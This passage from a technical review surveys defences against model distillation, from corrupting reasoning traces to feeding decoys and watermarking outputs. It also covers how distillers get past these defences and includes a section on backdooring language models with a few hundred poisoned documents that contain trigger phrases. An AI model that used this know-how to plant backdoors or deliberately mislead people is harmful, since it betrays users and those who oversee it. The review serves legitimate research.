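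The design of the language test also favoured the defence. It used ten versions of every problem, as a distiller would if it wanted several independent solutions to each one, and shared seeds remove that variety. A distiller who sent each problem once, with every problem in its own bucket, would receive independent samples and lose nothing. The assumption that a distiller sends many versions of each problem fits the campaigns Anthropic recognised by their many variations of one prompt, but not the conversations on every subject that a proxy service has collected from ordinary users. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* acknowledges that protection weakens as the number of buckets grows, and that a distiller who worked out how questions are sorted could send all similar ones through one account, or reword them so that they land in different buckets.

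Researchers who run large evaluations from many accounts with near-identical prompts are the most likely to be harmed by mistake. The replies they receive would be less varied than they appear, and statistics computed from those replies would be less reliable. The paper advises providers to give these researchers an approved way to query the model without shared random numbers.

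## Rewriting reasoning traces and retraining the teacher

Antidistillation sampling alters a reply token by token as the teacher generates it. A provider can also edit the finished trace, or retrain the teacher to write differently from the start. Most researchers who have tried either approach want the trace to stay readable to people. Showing only a summary would be simpler, but it would leave out steps that customers may want to check.

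### How a trace can inform a reader and mislead a student

Suppose a customer asks for the average speed of a train that leaves at 14:50, arrives at 17:20 and covers 200 kilometres. Both traces below are invented for illustration.

> *Before (invented):* I need the journey time first. From 14:50 to 17:20 is 3 hours. Wait, that's too long. 14:50 to 16:50 is 2 hours, and 30 more minutes makes 2.5. So the speed is 200 ÷ 2.5 = 80. The answer is 80 km/h.

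> *After (invented):* The average speed is 80 km/h, since 200 ÷ 2.5 = 80. The journey takes 2.5 hours: 14:50 to 16:50 is 2 hours, and 16:50 to 17:20 is 30 minutes. The answer is 80 km/h.

A student trained on the second trace learns to write "80 km/h" straight after the question, before it has worked out the journey time, so it loses the benefit of small steps. Many people would still find this trace clearer than the first, because it gives the same facts without the false start. They only have to check the solution, which they can do in any order, while the student has to produce one from left to right.

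*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduces PART, a method based on this difference. Its first step turns self-talk such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Let's" into plain statements. Its second step moves the main intermediate conclusions ahead of the reasoning that supports them, as in the train example. Ding and colleagues first used OpenAI's GPT-4o to do the rewriting, then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to imitate its rewrites at much lower cost.

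Their argument for removing self-talk is about gradients. Suppose the teacher wrote token $y$ and the student had given it probability $p_y$. The squared size of the correction to the student's logits is then

$$\sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_y$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If there were only two possible tokens, this would be 0.0002 for a token to which the student gave a probability of 0.99, and about 1.8 for one to which it gave 0.05. Tokens that surprise the student therefore dominate its training. Ding and colleagues found that words such as "Hmm" and "Wait" remained more surprising than average throughout training. They concluded that removing these words disturbs the student's learning a great deal and costs the reader almost nothing.

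Qwen2.5 students trained on about 17,000 public traces scored lower when the traces had been reformulated. The average score on two mathematics tests, a programming test and a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 60.8 to 49.8 for the student with 14 billion parameters and from 69.8 to 63.7 for the one with 32 billion. Smaller students lost between 6.5 and 10.2 points. Training on more reformulated traces did not make up for the loss. With a larger collection of 114,000 traces, a student with 7 billion parameters scored 56.1 when trained on the originals and 43.6 when trained on the reformulated versions, below the 49.9 it had reached with the 17,000 originals.

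These students are larger than those most defences have been tested on, and the losses are consistent. However, the comparison covers only two ways of distilling. Without the students' scores before any training, we cannot tell whether PART removed most of the benefit of distillation or a small part of it.

Ding and colleagues also collected 31 questionnaires, in which most participants judged a reformulated trace about as informative as the original and clearly preferred it to a summary. This is better evidence than a similarity score, but participants rated only how informative the text seemed. The survey did not test whether a customer could find a mistake in the reasoning, which some may also want to do.

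### Asking another model to spoil the trace

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* relies on a language model to determine what would harm a student, whereas PART's designers decided this in advance. This second model is instructed to rewrite the finished trace, and the customer sees only the new version. The first instruction asked for a trace that would be unhelpful for distillation but keep the correct answer.

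To find a better instruction, the researchers then had the model DeepSeek-V3.1 propose candidates over five rounds. They scored each candidate by using it to rewrite solutions to 100 GSM8K problems, training three small proxy students on the results and measuring how much accuracy the students lost. The highest-scoring instruction was to use "an esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon" that would obscure the reasoning for non-specialists.

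The teacher was the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Savani and colleagues used, and the rewriter was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The table gives the students' accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark and student | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Final answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
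| MATH, Llama-3.2-1B | 8.2 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| MATH, Llama-3.2-3B | 15.4 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.2 | 13.7 | 10.4 |

These students learned little more from the rewritten traces than from answers alone, so the rewriting removed nearly all the value of the reasoning. No other method in this section did as much damage in its own tests.

The test favours the defence, though, because the rewriter was about 17 times larger than the teacher. A company protecting its best model has no better model to do the rewriting. Student losses were still large in more realistic tests, where the teacher rewrote its own traces. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher as rewriter, the Llama-3.2-3B student scored 30.2 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 8.6 per cent with the large rewriter. When gpt-oss-120b was both teacher and rewriter, the student's score fell from 54.5 to 19.9 per cent.

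The same researchers also tried to calculate harmful changes to the trace directly. They shifted the numerical representations of its words in the direction that most increased a proxy student's error, then replaced each shifted representation with the nearest real word. This harmed students less than the plain instructions did, even though it explicitly aimed to increase student error, which is the provider's goal. It also needed a proxy student and much more computation.

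### Deleting sentences, and whether anyone notices

A distiller who recognises altered traces can discard them. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, therefore make inconspicuousness part of the problem:

$$\max_{\tilde{D} \in \mathcal{B}} \; \inf_{\mathcal{A} \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}\left(\mathcal{A}(\tilde{D});\, x\right)\right]$$

The provider chooses a set of altered traces $\tilde{D}$ from $\mathcal{B}$, the sets that would pass for normal. The distiller then chooses the available training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ that gives the student the lowest average error $\mathcal{L}$. Antidistillation sampling assumes a single training procedure and puts no explicit limit on how odd the text may look.

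Their method, TARS, deletes a few whole sentences from a trace, up to a limit of $k$. It relies on research by Bogdan and colleagues, who found that a small number of sentences, which they call thought anchors, have an outsized influence on the rest of a trace. Many of these sentences contain plans, doubts or proposed checks rather than calculations. TARS sorts sentences by type and deletes expressions of uncertainty first, then plans, then self-checks. Within each type, it starts with the sentences that later parts of the trace draw on most, as measured by the teacher's attention mechanism. It never deletes the problem statement or the final answer.

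On GSM8K and MATH, most students got worse as the number of deletions rose, while deleting random sentences did much less harm. The deletions had no effect on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They also did not harm Llama-3.2-1B on MATH, where it did poorly even when trained on clean traces. In one direct comparison on MATH, antidistillation sampling hurt a small Gemma student more than TARS did. The student scored 7.9 per cent after antidistillation sampling and 11.9 per cent after ten deletions per trace. But antidistillation sampling also cut the accuracy of the teacher's traces from 56 to 36 per cent, while TARS left it unchanged.

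How easily a distiller would notice TARS depends on how it checks the traces. A language model graded the quality of the MATH traces from one to five. Deleting ten sentences lowered the grade from 4.62 to 4.05, and deleting thirty lowered it to 2.56. GSM8K traces are shorter, so ten deletions had a larger effect, lowering the grade from 4.89 to 3.12. Hartman and colleagues also measured how similar the altered traces were to the originals in vocabulary and meaning. At most settings, TARS traces stayed closer to the originals than those from antidistillation sampling, but a distiller can't make this comparison because it never sees the originals.

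A competitor can compute perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, without the original trace. TARS did worse on this measure, with ten deletions raising perplexity on MATH by 46 per cent, compared with at most 7 per cent for antidistillation sampling. But this comparison makes antidistillation sampling look better than it is, because endless repetition is very predictable, and at one setting 59.5 per cent of its traces had degenerated into it.

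Hartman and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between cut traces and normal text:

$$k\,m\,\log\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

Here $m$ is the number of preceding tokens that influence the next one and $\gamma$ is the smallest probability the model gives any token. The limit grows in proportion to the number of cuts and does not depend on their length. But it is too loose to reassure a provider. With ten cuts, $m = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.001$, the limit is about 6,900, while a divergence of a few dozen can make detection almost certain.

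The deletions may also confuse a reader more than the grades suggest. In the first train trace above, TARS would first delete the sentence that begins "Wait", and the remaining text would give the journey time as 3 hours and then divide by 2.5.

### Changing how the teacher writes

PART, trace rewriting and TARS all need an extra step after the teacher has finished. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, instead trained the teacher to write traces that set a bad example. They changed only its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into logits. In effect, for each token $t$, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

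$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda\, m_t\, \mathrm{KL}(P_T, P_{\text{proxy}})$$

The first term keeps the teacher close to sample solutions. The second rewards it for next-token probabilities $P_T$ that differ from those of a small proxy student. Because $m_t$ is 1 within the reasoning and 0 within the final answer, the second term applies only to the reasoning. The objective is otherwise the same as the nasty teacher's. The sample solutions were the teacher's own replies to GSM8K problems, and training took only 100 steps.

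Li and colleagues protected two teachers, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Qwen3-8B. The DeepSeek model gained 1.5 points on GSM8K and 0.8 on MATH, but lost 2.4 and 0.1 on two tests of science and common-sense questions. Its Llama-3.2-1B student lost 9 to 21 points depending on the test, and a Gemma student of similar size lost 20 to 39. The common-sense scores fell even though the defensive training used only mathematics.

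Li and colleagues do not make clear what they measure these losses against. They describe the comparison student in one place as distilled from the unprotected teacher and in another as the original model without distillation. In the first case, the defence may only have cancelled the benefit of distilling, while in the second, distilling would have made the model worse than it was before. The paper's claim of "catastrophic" damage is much stronger under the second reading.

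In samples of 30, a language model judged between 19 and 31 per cent of DOGe's traces unnatural, depending on the benchmark. Li and colleagues treat this as a success because most traces passed, but a customer who meets odd traces that often will notice. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* reports that a different judge gave DOGe's traces 2.40 out of five, against 4.01 for the originals and 3.83 for traces rewritten with the winning instruction. Many of DOGe's traces had collapsed into repeated phrases. The weight $\lambda$ is also hard to set. At a third of the default value the defence gave little protection, and at about three times the default both teacher and student scored close to zero.

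The provider can spare trusted accounts the corrupted outputs by keeping the old last layer and swapping it in for them. This is feasible because the layer is a small part of the model. Rewarding a model for writing misleading reasoning may affect its character as well as its traces.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, avoid retraining. They build on Lippmann and Yang's finding that distilled models owe much of their improvement to imitating the style of a trace. Lippmann and Yang found that a student trained on synthetic traces with a uniform layout improved more than one trained on complex reasoning from a stronger model. This suggests that a provider might make its traces less useful for distillation by corrupting their style and leaving their content alone.

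They defined four styles to do this. "Scratchpad" is informal thinking aloud that never turns back, "distractor" opens with an irrelevant subject, "dead-end" reaches a wrong answer before starting again, and "jargon" is dense technical prose. For each style, the teacher answered 200 problems both normally and in the style. The average difference between its internal activations in the two cases, scaled to length one, is a steering vector $\hat{v}$. While the teacher writes a reply, the defence adds this vector to the activation $x$ at chosen layers:

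$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha\,\|x\|\,\hat{v}$$

The steering strength $\alpha$ is between 0.03 and 0.1, and for most styles the steering stops after 50 to 150 tokens so that the teacher can return to normal reasoning. Only users flagged by a classifier receive altered replies, and a secret key determines the style for each request so that a distiller can't learn to recognise a single pattern. Users cannot cancel the steering by asking for plain English, as they could if an instruction in the prompt set the style.

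With Gemma 3 12B as the teacher, three of the four students lost roughly 9 to 11 per cent on GSM8K, and the strongest, Qwen3-8B, lost 6 to 7 per cent on GSM8K and MATH. The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice questions. These losses are modest and depend on the classifier. When the defence altered half of the replies or fewer, students did about as well as with no defence, and the harm became pronounced only when it altered three quarters.

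### Where the explanation is weak

PART assumes that some features of a trace matter to students but not to readers, and the methods differ on which features these are. PART and TARS remove expressions of doubt. A typical DOGe trace contains more of them than usual, along with redundant checks, and it also harms students. Of the four steering styles, one forbids backtracking and another requires it, and both lowered most students' scores. If expressions such as "Wait" simply helped students learn, adding more of them should not hurt.

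More likely, all these methods make the trace less like what a capable model would normally write, and students learn less from unfamiliar text, whatever the change. But this explanation does not fit every result. The trace-rewriting researchers also told the teacher to solve problems directly in dense technical language, without a second model to rewrite its traces. Students trained on those traces scored within 3 points of students trained on normal ones. The teacher may not have followed the instruction while it reasoned, as can happen with a small model. If it did, much of the harm must come from something the rewriter does besides changing the vocabulary, such as merging or dropping steps.

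The gradient argument for PART also has a gap. A word may stay improbable throughout training because many other words would have served equally well in its place, so the student never learns to predict it. Its large corrections would then point in different directions each time and mostly cancel out. Ding and colleagues tested both steps of PART together, so the drop in scores could come entirely from moving the conclusions forward, which they justify better.

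There is less evidence about how these methods affect readers than about how they affect students. Except in the survey for PART, language models judged readability, and they may rate technical prose as more readable than a customer would. In the trace-rewriting tests, the instruction that harmed students most was to make the reasoning hard for non-specialists to follow. A model's grade of 3.83 does not show that a non-specialist customer could still use the trace.

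The explanation also implies that these defences can be reversed. If a trace keeps every fact that a person needs, another model can use those facts to write a normal trace. Ngo and Chattopadhyay tested this by having Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct rewrite their altered traces, with a general instruction to remove irrelevant remarks and write plainly. The rewritten traces were easy to learn from again, although the instruction did not mention any of the four styles. The distiller still has to pay for the rewriting.

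### What the methods cost and what happens to the answer

| Method | Cost to the provider | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| PART | A small model rewrites every trace, about 4% more computation for a teacher like DeepSeek-R1 | Unchanged |
| Trace rewriting | A second model, ideally a large one, rewrites every trace | Can change |
| TARS | The teacher reads each finished trace once more | Unchanged |
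| DOGe | One round of training, then often much longer replies | Can change or go missing |
| Stylistic corruption | Under five minutes of preparation, then slightly longer replies | Can change or go missing |

Editing a finished trace also makes the customer wait, because the provider cannot show the reasoning as the teacher generates it. PART edits one segment at a time, which should shorten the delay.

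Ngo and Chattopadhyay timed the methods that act while the model generates text on 20 GSM8K problems. The unaltered Gemma teacher took 200 seconds, the steered teacher 236 and antidistillation sampling 719. DOGe took 1,107 seconds. It produced each token as fast as the original model, but its replies averaged 1,465 tokens, compared with 247 for normal replies. Longer replies cost more for a provider that pays for computing power or a customer charged by the token, although Li and colleagues present DOGe as having no extra cost after training.

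PART and TARS keep the answer because they edit only the reasoning. In trace rewriting, the rewriter is told to keep the answer but can change it. With the large rewriter, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88.8 to 91.6 per cent because the rewriter corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. When the teacher rewrote its own traces, accuracy fell to 88.1 per cent. The rise came from having a better model check the work, which a provider could do without corrupting the traces, although the paper counts it as a benefit of the defence.

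DOGe and steering change the text the teacher builds on as it writes, so they can also change its answer. At a stronger setting than the main tests used, a steered teacher rounded a fraction too early and calculated a babysitter's pay as \$9.96 instead of \$10. In the comparison on Gemma, 1.0 per cent of steered replies and 4.9 per cent of DOGe's had no final answer, compared with 19.5 per cent for antidistillation sampling.

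Accuracy scores can hide such failures because several of these experiments add a closing prompt that makes the model state an answer even if its reasoning never reached one. Ngo and Chattopadhyay found that at a high setting of DOGe, the teacher's replies began well and then degenerated badly. A student trained on the unfiltered replies still reached 91 per cent accuracy with the closing prompt, because it had learned from the intact openings. The defence therefore spoiled the replies for readers but did little to prevent distillation.

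## Feeding decoys and wrong answers to suspected distillers

Stylistic corruption alters replies only for users whom a classifier flags, and it tries to keep the answers correct. A provider that trusted its classifier could go further and give flagged users false answers or decoys, which are false content meant to mislead whoever trains on it. Everyone else would get the model's real output. Because honest customers flagged by mistake would get the falsehoods too, the provider needs a reliable way to identify distillers. The falsehoods also need to do real harm to a student model trained on them.

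### Adaptive misinformation

The idea goes back to image classifiers. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, started from the observation that people who copy a classifier often lack suitable pictures. Someone copying a classifier of dog breeds might send it photographs of cats, or synthetic pictures made by distorting a few real ones. A classifier is usually less sure about pictures unlike those it trained on. Kariyappa and Qureshi strengthened this tendency by also training it to spread its probabilities evenly over all classes when it saw unrelated pictures. Its highest class probability, $y_{\max}$, then served to separate customers from copiers. The reply to a picture $x$ is

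$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{\nu(y_{\max}-c)}}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of true probabilities, $\hat f(x)$ is the list from a second model that gives wrong answers, and $c$ is the threshold. Kariyappa and Qureshi set $\nu$ to 1,000, so the reply switches almost completely from $f(x)$ to $\hat f(x)$ when a picture's score falls just below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, $f(x)$ makes up more than 99 per cent of the reply to a picture that scores 0.905, but less than 1 per cent of the reply to one that scores 0.895. The second model is trained to minimise $-\log(1-\hat f_y(x))$, where $\hat f_y(x)$ is the probability it gives to the correct class $y$, so it learns to make that probability as small as possible.

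In tests on four sets of pictures, the defence lowered the accuracy of copies by up to 40 per cent while lowering the provider's own accuracy by less than half a per cent. On Flowers-17, a set of pictures of 17 kinds of flower, a copy trained on 50,000 queries reached only 14.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 63.6 per cent when the provider used *Prediction Poisoning*, which falsifies every reply. But at the setting used for that comparison, the provider's accuracy for honest customers fell to about 91 per cent, from 98.2 per cent without a defence.

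Kariyappa and Qureshi attribute the gap to what copiers can still learn from the false replies. *Prediction Poisoning* distorts the true probabilities, but the result still resembles them. Even when they increased the distortion until the provider's classifier was always wrong, copies still classified about half of the handwritten digits and flowers correctly. Wrong answers from a separate model are much less related to the true ones. However, using a separate model had little or no advantage against copiers who used synthetic pictures and trained only on the top label.

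This test does not transfer well to language models. It works only if copiers cannot send normal-looking queries, but anyone can write an ordinary question, and the data analyst's prompt that Anthropic kept seeing was one. A language model's confidence is also low on many honest requests, so a confidence threshold would give the false answers mostly to customers with hard or unusual problems.

Other defences track each account's queries over time. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* describes three of them. PRADA raises an alarm when successive queries stop looking like normal use, QUEEN starts to distort the logits once a user's queries pass a threshold, and D-ADD looks for accounts whose queries have an unusual distribution. A distiller can get past all three by spreading its queries over many accounts, as the campaigns against Claude did. Kariyappa and Qureshi's rule doesn't have this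 weakness, because it evaluates each query separately.

### Fake tools in the leaked Claude Code

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent. Version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that lets anyone turn the scrambled published code back into readable form. According to *Inside Claude Code*, the file exposed over 512,000 lines of code, which people copied more than 40,000 times before Anthropic removed the package. Anthropic confirmed the leak and attributed it to human error.

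Claude Code works by calling tools, such as programs that read files or run commands. The prompt defines each tool by its name, purpose and required inputs. When the model writes a tool call, the client, which is the part of Claude Code on the customer's machine, runs the tool and returns the result. Records of these sessions are valuable to a distiller that wants to train its own agent.

*The Real Cost of AI Engineering* (2026) reproduces the code that attracted attention. The Claude Code client adds a field named `anti_distillation`, with the value `fake_tools`, to its request to Anthropic's server if four conditions are met. The client must have been built with the feature, the user must have started it from the command line, it must have access to test features that Anthropic reserves for its own service, and a remote setting whose name refers to "fake tool injection" must be on. If the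 client has no stored value for that setting, it treats the setting as off.

The leak did not include the server's code, so it doesn't show what the server did with the field. Many readers assumed that the server added definitions of non-existent tools to the prompt, but *The Real Cost of AI Engineering* claims that it inserted fake tool calls into the replies. The published lines are consistent with both explanations. They also don't show how often the setting was on or whether it made any student model worse. *Inside Claude Code* reports that Anthropic switched off several unreleased features when it built the released version, so this feature may not have been active in it.

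The more common reading has a practical problem. The server does not send the full prompt back to the customer, so a distiller who records the traffic sees a fake tool only if the model mentions or calls it in a reply. A decoy that stays in the prompt would therefore have little effect on a student model. If the model does call the fake tool, the client cannot run it and returns an error, which would disrupt honest users' sessions for no apparent reason. A distiller could also delete every call that ended in such an error. Anthropic may have intended something subtler, such as telling the model to mention the fake tools but never call them. It may also have wanted canaries, which identify a copy without harming it.

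The conditions in the code pick out users of one product rather than suspected distillers, although Anthropic could have turned the remote setting on for only some of those users. The client requests the decoys, so a distiller who collects Claude's replies with other software doesn't request them. A developer who read the code on the day of the leak expected serious distillers to get around the measure quickly, and thought Anthropic's real protection was probably legal.

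The same code contains an experiment that replaces the model's text between tool calls with summaries. According to a comment, the experiment is limited to Anthropic staff while the company measures its effect on speed and capacity. It withholds the original text but doesn't necessarily corrupt the output, since a summary can be accurate.

Google has stated its aim more openly but has revealed no more about its method. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning in the user's language. Google recognised the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning. Google's listed measures include "real-time proactive defenses that can degrade student model performance", which could equally mean feeding distillers false content or hiding the reasoning from them.

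### How many wrong answers a student can absorb

In the available experiments, a distiller still gets most of what it wanted even when the provider has correctly identified it and sends it wrong answers.

*DistillGuard* tested this with 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general conversation. The experiment replaced 5, 15 or 30 per cent of the teacher's replies with wrong ones, which the teacher wrote under instructions to solve the problem but reach a wrong answer. At 30 per cent, the student scored 66.6 per cent on competition mathematics, compared with 67.8 when trained on clean data. Its programming score rose from 91.5 to 93.9. Only its conversation suffered, with its grade falling from 8.20 out of ten to 7.63.

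In that test every customer received the same mixture, and the teacher's own mathematics score fell from 78.4 to about 60 per cent. The student therefore scored higher in mathematics than the service it had copied. But the student was already a capable model from the same family as the teacher, so part of its score probably reflects ability it had before distillation.

A provider that deceives only suspected distillers can give them nothing but wrong answers. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, tested how well models learn from wrong answers alone. They had a small Qwen model attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, producing 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones, and trained separate students on each set. On mathematics tests, the students trained only on wrong solutions improved 94.7 per cent as much as those trained on correct ones.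 On tests of science, general knowledge and programming, the average difference between the two groups was about one point.

Yu and colleagues found that one student improved even on the problems whose wrong solutions it had trained on, from about 13 to 34.6 per cent. A counterpart trained on correct solutions reached 36.4 per cent. When only 512 correct solutions were available, adding five wrong solutions for each correct one raised a small student's average mathematics score from 20.4 to 26.4 per cent. Yu and colleagues conclude that students mainly learn how to work through a problem. A solution that fails because of one slip still shows how to divide a problem into steps and reason through them.

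The teacher made these mistakes naturally, but a provider could deliberately introduce worse ones. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged traces on purpose in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They trained a student, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, on different versions of the data, each with about 4,600 traces. The table gives the student's average score on four mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

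| Training data | Student's score |
|---|---|
| None (the student before distillation) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that reach wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final explanation kept | 49.5 |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

Replacing 70% of the digits lowered the student model's score by 4.3 points, while replacing all of them destroyed its performance. Student models can evidently learn from examples with many false details, as long as some of the details still make sense. Putting the argument's steps out of order did more damage than making them false, and the worst versions left the student with a lower score than it had before training.

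But a distiller who looked at these traces would soon see that something was wrong. A sensible method with a wrong result is the hardest falsehood to notice, but it is also among the least harmful to a student model and probably the most harmful to a person who relies on the answer.

All these experiments measured skills. Isolated facts may be different, because a student with no other information about an obscure software library might well learn a false description of it.

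### Why 250 poisoned documents would not ruin a student

One large experiment seems to suggest that a provider needs very little false content. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The work was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor, so that the model would write gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

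A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its data. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the total. The same was true of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, which is closer to what a distiller does. When Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples they needed.

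The results from Souly and colleagues are not evidence that 250 decoys could make a student generally worse. The researchers were trying to leave general ability intact, since a backdoor that made the model noticeably worse would be easy to detect. They checked this on a 7-billion-parameter model with another backdoor, which made it switch from English to German after a trigger. Its score fell by at most one percentage point on any of eight standard benchmarks.

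The difference probably comes from the rest of the training data. No clean document includes the trigger, so nothing counteracts the poisoned documents. But many of the other examples train general skills, and every correct solution counteracts the false ones. At its highest dose, *DistillGuard* used about 3,000 wrong answers, and some 900 of them would have been to mathematics problems. That is more than three times the 250 poisoned documents, but the student's mathematics score fell by about one point.

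Decoys might still teach a student model a narrow habit. A few hundred recorded calls to a fake tool could perhaps lead it to call that tool in similar situations, which would inconvenience the rival's customers. Anthropic cautions in its account of the poisoning study that behaviours more complex than gibberish may not follow the same pattern. Even if the student learns the habit, it may not last. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant removed the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted during initial training. A rival that trained its agent by reinforcement learning might remove the habit without noticing it, because calling a tool that doesn't exist never helps to complete a task.

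## Marking outputs so that a copy can be recognised

A provider can mark its outputs so that a model trained on them learns a recognisable behaviour, which can identify the model's source even if it barely harms performance. The provider accepts that the copy will work but aims to prove where it came from, so that a distiller who sells or publishes it risks a lawsuit, government sanctions or the loss of customers. This deters distillers only if the proof convinces people other than the provider.

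Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that a distiller using a watermarked teacher has to avoid detection as well as learn from the outputs.

### The green-list watermark

The best-known design comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, who wanted to identify machine-written text, not copied models. To write each token, the provider's software takes four steps:

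1. It computes the model's logits as usual.
2. It feeds the previous token and a secret key into a hash function, which turns them into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
3. It uses that number to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list, containing a share $\gamma$ of all tokens, and a red list containing the rest.
4. It adds a constant $\delta$ to the logit of every green token, then samples.

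The green list changes with the previous token, so the watermark does not favour the same words throughout the text. As in antidistillation sampling, the shift matters mostly where the model has more than one plausible next token. With $\delta = 2$, the probability of a green token that competes with one equally likely red token rises from 50 to 88 per cent, while that of a red token that starts at 99.9 per cent stays above 99 per cent.

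To test a text, the provider needs the key but not the model. It recomputes the green list for each position and counts how many tokens are green. Someone who writes without the key will hit the green list about as often as its size predicts. For a text of $T$ tokens, of which $|s|_G$ are green, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{|s|_G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected in unmarked text, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green count in such text. Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the provider counts 80 green tokens in a 200-token text. Unmarked text of that length would contain 50 on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1, so the surplus of 30 gives $z \approx 4.9$. On the usual normal approximation, an unmarked text would score that high about once in two million times.

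Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4, which wrongly flags about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. With half the vocabulary green and $\delta = 2$, the test caught 98.4 per cent of marked texts of 200 tokens. Most of those it missed were highly predictable, such as passages the model had memorised. They also recommend counting each repeated word pair only once, because the test would otherwise flag human writing that keeps repeating a phrase that happens to be green.

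### What a student inherits

A student trained on marked text learns some of the teacher's preference for green tokens. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) called this effect radioactivity, because the marked text contaminates any model trained on it. In their main experiment, a Llama 2 chat model wrote 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, with a green-list watermark based on the two preceding tokens. They then trained an older 7-billion-parameter Llama model on mixtures in which 0 to 100 per cent of the pairs were watermarked. The marked text did not noticeably harm the student, which averaged 15.7 per cent on four benchmarks with fully marked data and 15.8 per cent with unmarked data.

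The ordinary watermark test works badly on the student's replies because each pair of tokens has its own, unrelated green list. The student learns to prefer green tokens only after pairs that appeared in its training text, and its choices after other pairs add noise to the test. Sander and colleagues therefore recreated the contexts in which the teacher had written its marked text. If testers have the student's weights, they can run marked text through it and record which token it predicts at each position. If they can only send prompts, they have to generate new replies and score the tokens that follow sequences common in the teacher's marked text.

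The test also works better if the provider knows which of its replies the student trained on. The table shows what share of the training data was marked when the test succeeded, along with the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if the student had never trained on marked text.

| What the tester can see | Knows the replies used in training | Does not know them |
|---|---|---|
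| The student's weights | 1%, p below $10^{-30}$ | 5%, p below $10^{-5}$ |
| Only the student's replies | 1%, p below $10^{-10}$ | 10%, p below $10^{-5}$ |

Distillers who hide behind thousands of accounts put the provider in the right-hand column. Stored records of suspicious traffic can move it partway towards the left-hand column. When 5 per cent of the student's training data was marked and the tester had access to the student's weights, p fell below $10^{-30}$ if a tenth of the stored replies used for the test had been used to train the student. Without access to the weights, the test took around 10,000 queries, which is feasible for a provider.

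A tester who doesn't correct for repeated text could accuse innocent companies. The test prompts contain marked text, and models tend to repeat wording from their prompts, so a model's reply can appear marked even if the model never trained on the teacher's outputs. When Sander and colleagues tested an unmarked student's replies without this correction, the average p-value was below $10^{-30}$, which looks like overwhelming evidence of distillation. After they stopped scoring sequences that appeared in the prompt or had already occurred, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

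The trace becomes much weaker as more preceding tokens are used to determine the green list. With one token, the average p-value in a test on replies was about $10^{-44}$. With two it was about $10^{-10}$, and with four about 0.04. Longer sequences recur less often, so the student has fewer chances to learn what tends to follow them. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained students on 200,000 question-and-answer pairs and found that the green-list trace disappeared with three preceding tokens, even in tests of a million tokens at a time. For SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google DeepMind developed for Gemini, the trace disappeared with two.

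### Choosing tokens the student will learn

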